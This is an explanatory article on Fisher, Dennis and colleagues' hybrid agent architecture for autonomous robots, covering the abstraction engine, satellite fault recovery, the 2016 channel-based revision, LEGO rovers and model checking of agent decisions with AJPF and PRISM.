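# Michael Fisher's hybrid agent architectures and abstraction engines for autonomous robots

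## The hybrid agent architecture and its first satellite controller

A hybrid agent architecture is a design for autonomous robots in which a small logic-based program, the rational agent, makes the high-level decisions and conventional control software moves the machine. Around 2010, a group of computer scientists and control engineers in England developed a version for satellites. Its most distinctive part is an abstraction engine between the agent and the control software. The engine turns sensor readings into statements the agent can reason about, such as "this thruster is broken", and the agent's decisions into commands for valves and thrusters.

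The problem came from satellite control. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit has to stay over one point on the equator, but sunlight, the gravity of the Sun and Moon, and the Earth's uneven shape all move it off position. A feedback controller handles this well. It repeatedly compares the satellite's position with its intended one and adjusts the thrusters to reduce the difference, following equations that engineers know how to analyse. But the method assumes that errors are small. If a fuel line bursts, the venting fuel can quickly carry the satellite out of position, and more thrust from the same thruster would not fix the problem. Something has to detect the failure, shut the line's valves and open those of a spare. *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010) treats that kind of step as outside a feedback controller's job. Operators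 on the ground could decide, but signals take time to reach Earth and return, and a satellite flying close to others, or to an asteroid, may not be able to wait.

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the work for 42 months from December 2008. Michael Fisher led the computer scientists at Liverpool and Sandor Veres led the control engineers at Southampton, according to the University of Liverpool's *Engineering Autonomous Space Software* page. Liverpool contributed programming languages for rational agents, while Southampton contributed mathematical models for control and prediction, and experience of writing control software for real satellites, according to the University of Southampton's *S. Veres* project page. Louise Dennis joined as a research associate in 2009 after three years of work on model checking agent programming languages, which mattered a good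 deal for what the group did next. The architecture was joint work. Dennis is first author of the papers that define it, with Fisher, Veres, Alexei Lisitsa and Nicholas Lincoln as co-authors. Fisher now holds a Royal Academy of Engineering chair at the University of Manchester, where Dennis is a Reader.

### Why decisions and control stay apart

Engineers call a system hybrid when its behaviour changes smoothly for a while and then jumps. A bouncing ball follows a smooth path until it hits the floor and abruptly changes direction. A satellite is also hybrid, because when a fuel line bursts it suddenly needs different hardware settings and perhaps a different controller.

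The traditional way to describe and program such a system is a hybrid automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, where continuous quantities change within each state. Equations called flow conditions determine how they change. Each state also has an invariant condition that must hold while the system is in that state. When it fails, the system has to move to another state, and jump conditions set the quantities' starting values there. One state for the satellite might be "fuel line 1 in use, on station", with an invariant that keeps the fuel pressure above some minimum.

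Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, grant that an engineer can encode every decision in one large automaton, but they object that this mixes the rules for choosing a thruster with the equations for firing it. This makes the code harder to understand, errors more likely, and the decision rules difficult to reuse on another machine.

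They also argue that it scales badly. The best-known automatic checkers for hybrid automata handle only linear ones, in which every condition is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Logic that a programmer would write as one step, such as "if this line is broken and no spare line is left, use the next thruster", must therefore become a chain of states with the same physics in each. The checker splits those states further as it traces the possible values.

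An accident investigator also wants to know why a system acted as it did, including what information it had and what it was trying to achieve. That explanation is difficult to extract from an automaton. *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* makes a similar point about neural networks and genetic algorithms, which can make a decision process compact but hide the reasons for a choice.

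The scaling objection is weaker against KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems that accepts much richer logical conditions than the linear checkers do. Dennis and colleagues object only that its language is low-level, which makes complex decisions cumbersome to write, and that its proofs take time and skilled users. They also concede that the two traditions complement each other, since specialists in hybrid automata simplify the decisions to study the physics, while the agent group does the reverse.

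The group's alternative was a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent. A belief is a statement that the program stores about itself or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is actively pursuing. These terms do not imply that the program has a mind. The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger (an event, such as a new belief), a guard (facts that must hold) and a body (the steps to take), and the program runs by matching events to plans. Anyone can see why the agent acted by looking up the belief, the goal and the plan. Lincoln, Veres and colleagues note in *An Agent Based Framework for Adaptive Control and Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicles* that others had already applied an early BDI program, the Procedural Reasoning System, to space shuttle malfunctions. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014),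 *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents*, Veres doubted that agent architectures are superior across the board, but said he liked robots whose reasoning resembles ours because people find them easier to understand and control.

Explicit beliefs and plans also suit model checking. A model checker determines whether a logical property holds in every possible run of a program, not just on the inputs chosen for a test. The property might be that the agent never takes a certain action while it holds a certain belief. This is feasible only if there are finitely many situations to examine. Fuel pressure, as a real number, has infinitely many values, but "broken" and "not broken" are only two. In 2010 model checking the satellite's agent was still future work, and the verification of satellite formations came later.

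### Four engines and the traffic between them

In 2010, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues set out the full architecture in *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems*. The architecture has four engines, written Π, Ω, A and R, and four sets of data that pass between them.

| Symbol | What it is | In the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Physical engine: the feedback controller, with access to sensors and switches | Fires thrusters, opens and closes valves |
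| Ω | Continuous engine: numerical calculation on request | Plans a path back to the assigned position |
| A | Abstraction engine: translation in both directions | Turns a low pressure reading into "broken" |
| R | Reasoning engine: the rational agent | Chooses between a spare fuel line and a spare thruster |
| Δ | Sensor data from Π | Current, voltage and fuel pressure of a thruster |
| Σ | Shared beliefs, which A and R can both read and change | `broken(x)` |
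| Γ | Actions that R has requested | `change_fuel_line(x, 1)` |
| Q | Queries that R wants Ω to answer | `plan_approach_to_centre(P)` |

Information travels up from Δ to Σ by abstraction, modelled as a function, *abs*, from sensor data to shared beliefs. Decisions travel down by reification, *rei*, which turns the abstract requests in Γ and Q into sequences of instructions for Π or calls to Ω.

The state of the whole system at any moment is the tuple ⟨Π, Ω, A, R, Δ, Σ, Γ, Q⟩. The authors then give an operational semantics, a set of rules for which steps can take the system from one such state to the next. Most of the rules are simple. When R asks for an action γ, the set Γ becomes Γ ∪ {γ}. When A carries the action out, the rule reads roughly as follows: if γ is in Γ, and reifying γ changes A to A′ and Π to Π′, then

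⟨Π, Ω, A, R, Δ, Σ, Γ, Q⟩ → ⟨Π′, Ω, A′, R, Δ, Σ, Γ \ {γ}, Q⟩.

The rules depend very little on how each engine works internally, so another team could swap in a different agent language or controller. Reifying one request may take several hardware commands, but the semantics merges them into a single step. It therefore cannot represent a state in which only half the valves have moved during a change of fuel line.

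Calculations take time and sensor data keeps arriving, so the semantics splits each calculation into two rules, one for the request and one for the answer. The requesting engine holds an unfilled variable V and continues with other work until Ω supplies a value.

An agent could in principle read the sensors itself, without a separate abstraction engine. *Agent Based Approaches to Engineering Autonomous Space Software*, an earlier short paper by the same five researchers (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2010), gives a practical reason for the separation. Logical reasoning is slow compared with the flow of sensor data, and an agent that does both jobs gets "clogged" with small changes. When the jobs are split, A keeps up with the data and R receives only the changes that might call for a decision.

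Most of the case for the continuous engine comes from the control engineers. Lincoln and colleagues imagine a robot that picks its next manoeuvre from a precomputed table. The right choice depends on the robot's current motion, the obstacles ahead, the wear in its motors and any outside disturbance. Even with only ten cases for each of these four factors, the table needs 10,000 entries. They argue that letting the agent simulate the near future when it needs to is more efficient. Their version of the architecture has only three engines and folds abstraction into the physical one. The larger group eventually kept the abstraction engine and removed the continuous one, in *Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016).

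### A burst fuel line and a satellite out of position

The first full example in *Declarative Abstractions* is a simulation of a single satellite in geostationary orbit, built in MATLAB's Simulink toolkit. The satellite had thrusters in the X, Y and Z directions, each with two fuel lines, and the team could add spare thrusters. They wrote both A and R as agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language built for verification, although they say they chose it purely for convenience.

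Suppose a line feeding the first X thruster bursts. The physical engine sends out a text tag, `xthruster1`, followed by numbers including the current, voltage and fuel pressure. A thin layer of Java code rewrites this as a logical statement, `thruster(x, 1, C, V, P)`, which still contains the numerical values; in normal running, P might be 65.3. Whenever such a statement arrives, A checks it against a plan. If the pressure is below 1 (unit unstated) and `broken(x)` is not already among the shared beliefs, A adds it. R receives only the belief that something in direction x is broken, without the current, voltage or exact pressure.

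R also has a shared belief about which thruster and which fuel line are in use, and it has two plans for a breakage. If the thruster is on its first line, R requests a change of fuel line:

`broken(X) : {B thruster_bank_line(X, N, 1)} ← perform(change_fuel_line(X, N))`

Here the trigger comes before the colon, the guard is in braces, and B means "the agent believes". If the thruster is already on its second line, R instead requests `change_bank(X)`, which switches to the next thruster in the row.

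For example, a request to change the fuel line goes into Γ, and A adopts it as a goal. A's plan for that goal issues one command that sets four valves to off, off, on, on, and the Java layer translates it into the form that the Simulink model expects. A then updates the shared beliefs to record that the thruster is on line 2 and no longer broken. If the pressure is still below 1, A puts `broken(x)` back. R's guard for the second line now matches, so R requests a new thruster. A reifies that request as three commands, which point the bank at thruster B + 1, switch off thruster B, and switch on thruster B + 1.

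R's code contains no valve settings or pressures, so an engineer could change the threshold or the plumbing without editing it. But this also makes R depend entirely on A's output. A faulty pressure sensor that reads zero would produce the same `broken(x)` as a burst pipe, and R could not distinguish the two.

The other path through the system starts when new location data arrives, as six numbers. Each time, A queries Ω about whether the satellite is within an acceptable distance of its assigned place. The answer is `in` or `out`, and if it has changed, A updates the shared belief `proximity_to_centre`. If the belief becomes `out`, perhaps because venting fuel has pushed the satellite away, R adopts the goal of returning to the centre and puts a query for a plan in Q. R's query contains no coordinates, so A adds the current location before passing the request to Ω, which calculates a path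 and a controller to follow it. R suspends this intention until the name of the finished plan appears among the shared beliefs, then requests that A execute the plan. A instructs Π to switch to the new controller. When the satellite is back within bounds, the belief changes to `in`, and R requests the ordinary position-keeping controller again.

A burst fuel line can trigger both the repair and the return to position at once. The agent language interleaves its plans, so the programmer can write the two separately without specifying their order. According to Dennis and colleagues, the simulated satellite recovered its orbital position and held it while dealing with thruster failures ranging from short circuits to burst fuel lines.

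Lincoln and colleagues report a harder version that relies more on prediction. The satellite began 10 km from its intended position after a failed insertion into orbit, and one thruster steadily lost power. The simulation included disturbances from the Sun, the Moon and the Earth's shape, but the agent made its predictions with simpler equations that left them out. When the agent detected a weak thruster, it had Ω simulate the current plan again with the reduced thrust and return a yes or no. Below 98% efficiency, the precomputed sequence of thruster firings missed the target region, and the agent looked for a new plan. Using feedback to follow the path worked with greater losses of power, but took too long at very low efficiencies. This is better evidence for the design than the burst line alone, because the satellite still reached its position even though the agent's model was inaccurate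 in known ways. The evidence still comes from one simulated satellite, with faults that the team chose. Tests on laboratory hardware at Southampton came later in the project.

The group also tried to measure whether the agent approach keeps programs small. In *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Control Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2010) built a conventional finite state machine for the same thruster faults and compared the two programs as they added spare thrusters, up to a total of five. Each new thruster added seven lines to the abstraction engine and none to the reasoning engine. They reported that the state machine grew "more than linearly", while another version of the paper, *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Autonomous Control Systems*, describes the growth as exponential. A handful of sizes on one chart can't really settle which is right. The comparison also sets lines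 of code against states and table entries, and the same people wrote both programs. Much of the saving comes from rules with variables, since `broken(X)` covers every thruster while the state machine needed new states for each one. That is a real advantage, but a state-machine tool that allowed such variables might close much of the gap.

### The trouble with the abstraction engine's code

Dennis and colleagues were least happy with the design's distinctive component, the abstraction engine. They had hoped that a reader could see the two functions, *abs* and *rei*, more or less directly in its program, but they found abstraction and reification "not so easy to 'read off' from the code". Abstraction is nearly that visible for thruster faults, where one short plan takes a pressure reading to `broken`. It is not for position, because the plan that fires on new location data calls a calculation,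 waits, deletes the result so that the next call will work, and stores an intermediate belief, and a different plan then produces the shared belief available to R. Reification is also hard to pick out, because the three commands that change a thruster sit among lines that keep the shared beliefs consistent.

The published listing supports their point. R sends the request `change_fuel_line` with the thruster's number, but A's only plan for that request is for thruster 1. As written, if the satellite had already moved to its second thruster and the first fuel line there burst, R would make the right decision but A would have no plan to carry it out. The running program may well have been different, since Dennis and colleagues describe their copy of the code as slightly tidied up. Still, the slip is in the translation between the two programs, so a reader who checked only the reasoning engine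 would miss it.

Dennis and colleagues concluded that they had used the wrong kind of language. BDI languages are for making decisions, and turning a pressure reading into a yes or no involves little decision-making. They suggested that stream processing, a database technique that runs standing queries over data as it arrives, would suit abstraction better, but they were less sure it would help with reification. A better language would make the abstractions easier to read, but an engineer would still have to choose them. Veres told Muehlhauser in 2014 that it was still unclear whether abstractions good enough for reliable decisions can always be found for complex environments.

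## How practical systems changed the abstraction engine

By 2016 the group had moved the architecture from simulated satellites to a waste-sorting robot arm, a simulated convoy of cars and a LEGO robot for schoolchildren. They built all three with EASS, a variant of Gwendolen that comes with Java classes for connecting agents to outside software. EASS kept the 2010 arrangement in which the abstraction engine and the reasoning engine are both BDI agents. But none of the three systems fitted the 2010 design exactly, so Dennis and colleagues revised it to match what they had built.

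### Three systems with no continuous engine

The robot arm sorts items on a tray, for ordinary recycling or for nuclear waste. Computer vision software identifies each item and its location, and publishes both through the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages over named channels. The abstraction engine removes the locations and passes only the object types to the reasoning engine, which then has beliefs such as "there is a brick". The reasoning engine decides to send plant matter to compost, paper to recycling, and bricks to landfill. The abstraction engine adds the location back to each instruction and publishes it on another channel, which the arm's controller reads. The controller also reports what it is doing, so the reasoning engine can wait for the arm to finish before sending the next instruction.

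A later version had to open a canister before sorting the contents. The arm lifted the canister into a set of v-shaped grooves for a pneumatic cutting tool, but in the demonstrator a laser pen only marked the place to cut, so the test pieces weren't destroyed. To simulate faulty equipment, the team had a pen fail, and the reasoning engine instructed the arm to use a different one. This is much the same decision as switching a satellite to a spare fuel line, but made on real hardware. Unlike the satellite's agent, which could not assess its pressure sensors in this way, the agent also reasoned about how accurate and reliable the vision system's information was, although Dennis and colleagues don't explain how.

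In the convoy, a person drives the lead car and the others follow automatically, using one of two controllers to keep their distance. In normal formation, the controller combines distance sensors with wireless messages from the lead car about braking and acceleration. This lets all the followers respond smoothly and drive close enough together to save fuel. The other controller uses the sensors alone and needs a larger gap. The abstraction engine mostly monitors the distance sensors and the "pings" that show whether the wireless link is working. If the agent believes that communication has failed, it switches to the sensor-only controller.

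The agents also manage joining and leaving. To join, a driver signals the lead car and specifies a position in the convoy. The lead car's agent instructs the car that will be behind the newcomer to drop back. When the gap is large enough, the system tells the driver to change lane, then takes control of the new car and closes up the convoy. The group built the system mainly as a test case for verification. Vehicle controllers in MATLAB were connected to the racing car simulator TORCS. Each car had its own abstraction engine and reasoning engine, and the agents exchanged messages through the Java layer. In 2016 the group was transferring the system to four-wheeled robots for outdoor tests.

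Louise Dennis developed the LEGO activity to teach children about space exploration, according to the University of Liverpool's *Louise Dennis* page. Children drive a LEGO robot and imagine that it is a planetary rover. They then see how simple thresholds turn its sensor readings into beliefs such as `obstacle` or `path`, and write the rules that determine what the robot does when a belief appears or disappears, perhaps "turn right when there is an obstacle". The first version used LEGO NXT robots connected to laptops by Bluetooth. The robots' sensors returned readings only when the software polled them, whereas the sensors in the arm and the convoy published data continuously.

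All three systems left out the continuous engine, the part of the 2010 design that calculated and predicted on request. Dennis and colleagues concluded that it was not a fundamental requirement. That seems right, but the agents in these systems, unlike the satellite's, had little need to look ahead in their tasks.

### Why the first rovers lagged

The LEGO activity worked well, but the robot sometimes took longer to respond to the children's rules than Bluetooth delays could explain. The group investigated, and the abstraction engine was the likely cause.

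Suppose the distance sensor returned 50. The Java layer rewrote the number as a logical statement, `distance(50)`, which the abstraction engine added to its beliefs. Because the engine was a BDI agent, it then had to find and run a matching plan. It repeated these steps for each new reading, just to check whether the distance was below some limit, which takes one comparison in ordinary Java.

The abstraction engine protected the reasoning engine from the large volume of readings, as intended, but it was the same slow kind of program as the reasoning engine and had to process the data where it arrived fastest.

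Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time BDI Agents*, also argue that existing BDI systems can respond late or stop responding when overloaded, because they do not represent time explicitly when they make decisions. Their own system gives goals deadlines and priorities, and schedules tasks to meet them. However, they acknowledge that it ignores the time the agent spends running its reasoning loop, which seems to be what slowed the rovers. A faster abstraction engine only reduces the number of things the reasoning engine has to process, and the reasoning loop still takes time to run.

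### Channels in place of engines

The revised semantics keeps the abstraction engine and the reasoning engine, but treats the rest of the robot as a collection of channels.

| Symbol | 2010 design | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Physical engine | Set of output channels |
| Δ | Sensor data from the physical engine | Set of input channels |
| Ω | Continuous engine | Removed |
| Q | Queries for the continuous engine | Removed |
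| A, R | Abstraction and reasoning engines | Kept |
| Σ, Γ | Shared beliefs and requested actions | Kept |

The state of the system is now the tuple ⟨Δ, Π, A, R, Σ, Γ⟩. The system can have any number of channels, which suits the robot arm better than a single physical engine did, because the arm's vision program and controller are separate and also communicate directly with each other. This flexibility has become more useful. A later book chapter, *Autonomous Systems Architectures*, describes agents surrounded by a growing number of components, including image classifiers, planners and learning systems. The revision also no longer requires A to work with data in logical form.

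Without Ω and Q, the semantics loses three rules for queries and two for calculations. A robot can still request a calculation by sending the request on an output channel and later reading the answer from an input channel. The 2010 semantics tied each answer to the variable that was waiting for it, but now the programmer has to write code in A or R to match answers to requests. If a rover asked for paths to two rocks and the answers came back in the opposite order, a program that didn't match them correctly could send the rover to the wrong rock.

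Dennis and colleagues illustrate the new rules with a LEGO rover that has to turn right. They write the abstraction engine as A = ⟨B, P, I⟩, where B is its set of beliefs, P its plans and I a stack of commands waiting to run. One output channel, `pilot`, carries commands to the robot over Bluetooth, and the other, `gui`, sends status information to the screen.

1. R puts `turn_right` in Γ. At this point A has no beliefs, so A = ⟨∅, P, I⟩.
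2. A reads the request, which removes it from Γ. Now A = ⟨{do(turn_right)}, P, I⟩.
3. A's plans reify the request as two commands, one for each wheel, and put them on top of the stack: `pilot(right.back())` and then `pilot(left.forward())`.
4. A publishes the first command. The `pilot` channel was empty and `gui` already contained an obstacle notice, so Π changes from {∅, {obstacle}} to {{right.back()}, {obstacle}}.
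5. A publishes the second command in the same way. With the right wheel running backwards and the left wheel forwards, the robot turns right.

After step 4, A has sent a command for one wheel but not the other. Unlike the 2010 semantics, the new version can represent this half-finished state, so an engineer could check what would happen if the Bluetooth link failed at that moment. But a request now leaves Γ as soon as A has read it, so an empty Γ does not mean that the robot has carried out R's request. R has to get that information another way, such as from the progress reports of the robot arm's controller.

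The example for incoming data starts with two sensor channels, Δ = {{50}, {⟨1, 5, 6⟩}}. The first holds a distance reading for an object 50 centimetres away, and the second holds a colour reading from an almost black surface. A reads the distance channel, removes the 50 and stores it as a belief, which gives Δ = {∅, {⟨1, 5, 6⟩}} and A = ⟨{distance(50)}, P, I⟩. The colour reading is still unread, and R has not received anything yet. A still has to compare the distance with a threshold and, if the object is close enough, add `obstacle` to the shared beliefs Σ.

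Here A is still an agent that stores readings as logical statements. The revision allows this but no longer requires it, so a plain Java program could compare the value 50 with the threshold directly.

### The second rovers and the evidence for the change

EASS needed few changes, partly because its code had never enforced a single input and a single output channel. The group dropped support for continuous engines and made agent-based abstraction engines optional. They then rebuilt the LEGO activity with newer EV3 robots, Android tablets and an abstraction engine written as an ordinary Java class. This class polls an ultrasonic sensor and a light sensor, produces beliefs from their readings, and turns the agent's decisions into motor commands. The reasoning engine is still a rational agent. The children write its rules on the tablet, which also displays the sensor data and resulting beliefs.

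Feedback from teachers and demonstrators suggested that the new version, without the lag, was better for the children. This is fairly weak evidence about abstraction engines, because the robots, the computers and the abstraction engine all changed at once, and Dennis and colleagues report no timings for either version. The newer equipment could account for some of the improvement.

Speed is also hard to judge from this activity, because some of the delay is deliberate. Children experience the signal delay between the Earth, the Moon and Mars, and LEGO Rovers' *Workshops and Events* page lists controlling a robot on the Moon as one stage of a workshop. A better test would run both abstraction engines on the same robot with the same rules and measure the time between a sensor reading and the motor command.

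The group was still quite likely right about the cause, because matching plans takes more work than comparing two numbers and they were reporting a fault in their own framework. The paper doesn't show how large the saving was, or whether it would matter on a faster computer.

The Java class also does not resolve the group's original complaint that the abstraction engine's code was hard to read. The 2016 change was for speed, and Dennis and colleagues do not argue that the Java version is clearer.

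### What a threshold misses

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction engines relied almost entirely on thresholds. This causes trouble when a reading hovers around the limit. Dennis (2018), in *Reconfigurable Autonomy*, describes a LEGO rover that believes there is an obstacle whenever the distance is below 30. Suppose that the unit is centimetres, the rover is standing about 30 centimetres from a wall, and a slightly noisy sensor returns one reading per second:

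31, 29, 32, 29, 31, 29

The abstraction engine adds `obstacle` at the second reading, removes it at the third, and so on. The belief changes five times in six readings, although neither the robot nor the wall has moved. Each change can trigger a rule, so the robot might needlessly start to turn and then drive forward again. The reasoning engine also has to process every change, the kind of work the abstraction engine was supposed to prevent.

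Engineers can easily fix this case by using two limits. If the engine added `obstacle` only below 28 and removed it only above 33, the earlier readings would change nothing. Other problems require remembering more past data. On the 2010 satellite, a slow leak that lowered the fuel pressure from 65.3 by 10 a minute would go unreported for more than six minutes, until the pressure fell below the threshold of 1, though the trend would be obvious much earlier. The 2010 semantics gave the abstraction engine a log of past sensor data, but Dennis and colleagues' implementation kept only the latest data.

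In 2016 they proposed using stream processing tools such as Esper and ETALIS, which look for patterns in data as it arrives. They had suggested stream processing in 2010 too, and at some point the group had a working prototype. Dennis's 2018 report collects unpublished notes from the Reconfigurable Autonomy project, one of the projects that funded the 2016 paper, so the prototype may well be older than the 2016 proposal. It ran on Esper and used a language by Alexei Lisitsa, one of the architecture's original designers. In this language, every piece of data has a name and a time, and a "stream transformer" turns one stream into another. For example, a transformer can report a high average speed whenever

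average[0,−5](speed) > 30,

which means that the average over the last five seconds is above 30. A condition can also require that every reading in some period passed a test. If the rover by the wall needed three seconds of readings below 30 before it believed in an obstacle, the flickering would stop. But the rover would also react later to real obstacles. If someone put a box 25 centimetres in front of a rover moving at 10 centimetres per second, the rover would hit it after 2.5 seconds, before the condition could be met.

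A more ambitious aim in the notes was for the agent to adapt to a change of sensor by changing the transformer itself. If an engineer replaced the rover's distance sensor with a touch sensor, for example, the agent was supposed to work out that `obstacle` now meant "the touch sensor is pressed". Dennis leaves open how it would do this. Transformers could not yet turn one command into a sequence, such as closing one valve and opening another, so the prototype lacked a basic part of reification.

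Stream processing does not seem to have become a standard part of the group's systems. Dennis's later keynote paper, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, still describes an agent that relies on other components to send it alerts, typically binary, when a value reaches a threshold. The systems in that paper do monitor streams of events, but to check the assumptions behind a verification, and an abstraction engine still supplies the beliefs. EASS has lasted too. Dennis and Fisher cover it in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, along with an abstraction engine for a driverless car.

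A collaborator of Dennis helped develop the closest match to the 2016 proposal, a language that turns timed conditions on sensor streams into beliefs for BDI agents. The test case was the inspection of a nuclear plant. Developers still have to write the conditions by hand, deciding, for example, how many seconds of close readings count as an obstacle.

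## What verifying the agent proves about the robot

The group kept its agents small and logical partly so that a model checker could examine every possible run. For a robot, the obvious property to check is that nothing bad ever happens. In temporal logic this is □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments" and ¬ means "not". But proving this would require a model of the motors, the sensors and everything the robot might meet, and any mistake in the model would carry into the proof. In 2013 Dennis and colleagues proposed proving □B¬bad instead, where B means "the agent believes". They explain this to mean that the agent never believes that something bad happens.

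The second property can hold when the first is false. Suppose a satellite's fuel line bursts while its pressure sensor is stuck at 65.3. The thruster is broken, but the agent never believes that it is. The second property is therefore weaker, but it concerns only the program and there are finitely many situations to check. Dennis and colleagues argue that this is often the right thing to verify, because the agent replaces a human operator and engineers have other ways to analyse the control system. An operator who shuts off a working fuel line because of a faulty gauge has still followed the correct procedure.

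Strictly, □B¬bad means that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This is slightly stronger than □¬B bad, which means that the agent never believes something bad is happening. The group's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), accepts B only in front of simple positive statements such as `broken(x)`, so in practice □¬B bad is the one to check.

AJPF can also refer to an agent's goals, its intentions and its latest action. With ◇ for "at some future moment" and I for "intends", one property of a rescue robot is

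B human(X, Y) → ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human)).

If the robot believes a human is trapped at some position, then eventually it either intends to free the human or believes that the human is free. This property concerns only what the robot tries to do, so it might still fail to lift the rubble.

### Trying every input

At run time, the abstraction engine turns a pressure reading of 0.4 into `broken(x)`. During verification, a small program replaces the abstraction engine, sensors and thrusters, and gives the reasoning engine shared beliefs at random. This program is meant to be an over-approximation, a model of the environment that allows every input that could occur and some that could not.

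The method has four steps:

1. An engineer reads the abstraction engine's code and lists every shared belief that it can add or remove. For the satellites these covered whether the satellite was close to its position, which thrusters were broken, which fuel lines were in use, and whether a plan had arrived.
2. AJPF runs the reasoning engine's actual code. Wherever the environment would pick beliefs at random, AJPF follows every possible choice. It can do this because it runs on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and take another branch.
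3. The engineer writes any assumptions about the world as explicit premises of the theorem.
4. The engineer combines the theorem with separate results about the control system, by hand or with an automatic prover.

If a property holds for every input in the over-approximation, it also holds for every input that can occur. A failure is harder to interpret because it may depend on an impossible input. In one study, AJPF explored a case in which a driver was braking and accelerating at the same time, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

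To limit the search, their environment changed shared beliefs only when the agent took an action, as if reasoning took no time. The check therefore didn't cover cases where a belief changes while the agent is still reasoning, as can happen in reality.

A simple search robot on a 3 × 3 grid shows how the last two steps work. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. To get from there to actually finding the human, Dennis and colleagues added three premises:

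- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square.
- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The human does not move.

An automatic prover then derived that the robot eventually finds the human. The proof fails without the third premise, because the robot and the human could keep missing each other.

Explicit premises are easier to inspect than assumptions inside a simulation, but someone still has to inspect them. In the published code, the robot records that it is in a new square just before it moves there, so the second premise is briefly false even when the motors work perfectly. A weaker premise, that the robot always reaches a square soon after recording it, would repair the argument.

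### Satellites in formation

The largest of the 2013 studies involved satellites in low Earth orbit. Such a satellite is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with many problems alone. A leader agent assigned four satellites to positions in a line or a square. Each satellite's agent requested a plan for reaching its position, carried it out, and switched fuel lines if one broke.

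The group had not written this code with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent introduced hardware faults, and on laboratory hardware, where people pushed the satellites off course. They then used a dual-core laptop to run AJPF on the reasoning engines.

| What AJPF proved, given the premises | Thrusters that could fail | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
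| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| It eventually believes this, or believes a thruster is broken | X, Y and Z | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position, despite failures | X only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The leader eventually believes the satellites are in a line | None | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

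The first result assumes that a request for a plan eventually produces one, and that carrying out a plan eventually leads the agent to believe it has arrived. To conclude that the satellite really is in position, an engineer would also have to show that the planner, the controller and the sensors work.

The longest check is not very informative, because its conclusion holds as soon as the agent believes that any thruster is broken, whatever the agent does next. The third result covers recovery, but it depends on two more assumptions. The first is that changing the fuel line eventually leads the agent to believe the thruster works again. The second is that a broken thruster never leads to an aborted manoeuvre, which is partly an assumption about the agent itself, since the agent decides when to abort. The group could check this result only for the X thruster, because including the conditions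 for all three thrusters made the problem too large.

Verification suffers from state explosion because the number of possible input sequences multiplies each time the agent's beliefs can change. Three thrusters that may each be working or broken give eight combinations per change, so five changes give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences, before counting positions, plans or messages. The group usually had to restrict the inputs further, for instance by allowing a satellite only the middle position. Dennis and colleagues list the allowed inputs beside each result.

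The leader had no abstraction engine, so the group worked out the leader's possible inputs from the messages the other agents could send. These inputs excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

Even with these limits, there is good evidence that model checking is useful, because it found problems that simulation and hardware tests had missed. The problems arose when information changed quickly. In one case, the agent had already aborted a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a repaired thruster suddenly broke again. The group added plans for both cases.

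### Faster checks and probabilities

Dennis and colleagues called AJPF's slowness their most urgent problem. They also wanted to replace premises like "planning always succeeds", which nobody can guarantee, with probabilities. They wanted to prove, for example, that if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, there is a 97% chance that the agent never believes anything bad has happened.

The group later modified AJPF to export its model of an agent to other model checkers, including Spin and the probabilistic checker PRISM, but AJPF still has to explore the program to build that model. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes a simpler agent, the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), that avoids this step because a translator turns its program directly into a PRISM model. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief and handles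 all new events in each reasoning cycle, so the model doesn't have to track which events are still waiting.

If at most one plan can apply to each event, the model is a Markov chain, in which every step has a fixed probability. If several plans can apply, it is a Markov decision process, and PRISM calculates the lowest and highest probabilities over all the ways of choosing between the plans.

One test of LISA used a program for a boat that searches for mines. The decision-process version had 270,268 states. PRISM took 38 seconds to build the model and 1.9 seconds to calculate that the boat's probability of completing its mission within 100 steps was at least 0.6357.

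That is far faster than the satellite checks, even though this check covered about sixteen times as many states as the largest of them. But AJPF runs the agent's own code, while PRISM checks a translation of it, so an error in the translator could make the result wrong. The probability also depends on numbers that the designer enters. In the boat's program, these include a 0.5 probability that the sea becomes too rough and a 0.6 probability that human operators then tell the boat to continue. Izzo and colleagues do not report measurements behind these figures, so the result is better read as a demonstration of speed than as an estimate of how a real boat would perform.

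LISA can also use the model while the robot is running. PRISM spends most of its time building the model, so an agent could keep the finished model and quickly check which of several plans is most likely to succeed.

### When another component decides what is safe

For their cruise-control study, Dennis and colleagues chose a problem whose physics other researchers had already analysed. Their agent tried to reach the speed limit and braked when the gap to the car in front became unsafe. AJPF proved

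□(A accelerate → B safe),

where A refers to the agent's latest action. Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front.

The agent does not calculate that distance. In the group's tests, a Java simulation compared the cars' positions and speeds and sent the result to the abstraction engine, which gave the reasoning engine the belief `safe`. The rule for the comparison came from *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), in which Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that cars obeying the rule do not collide, for any number of cars and lanes.

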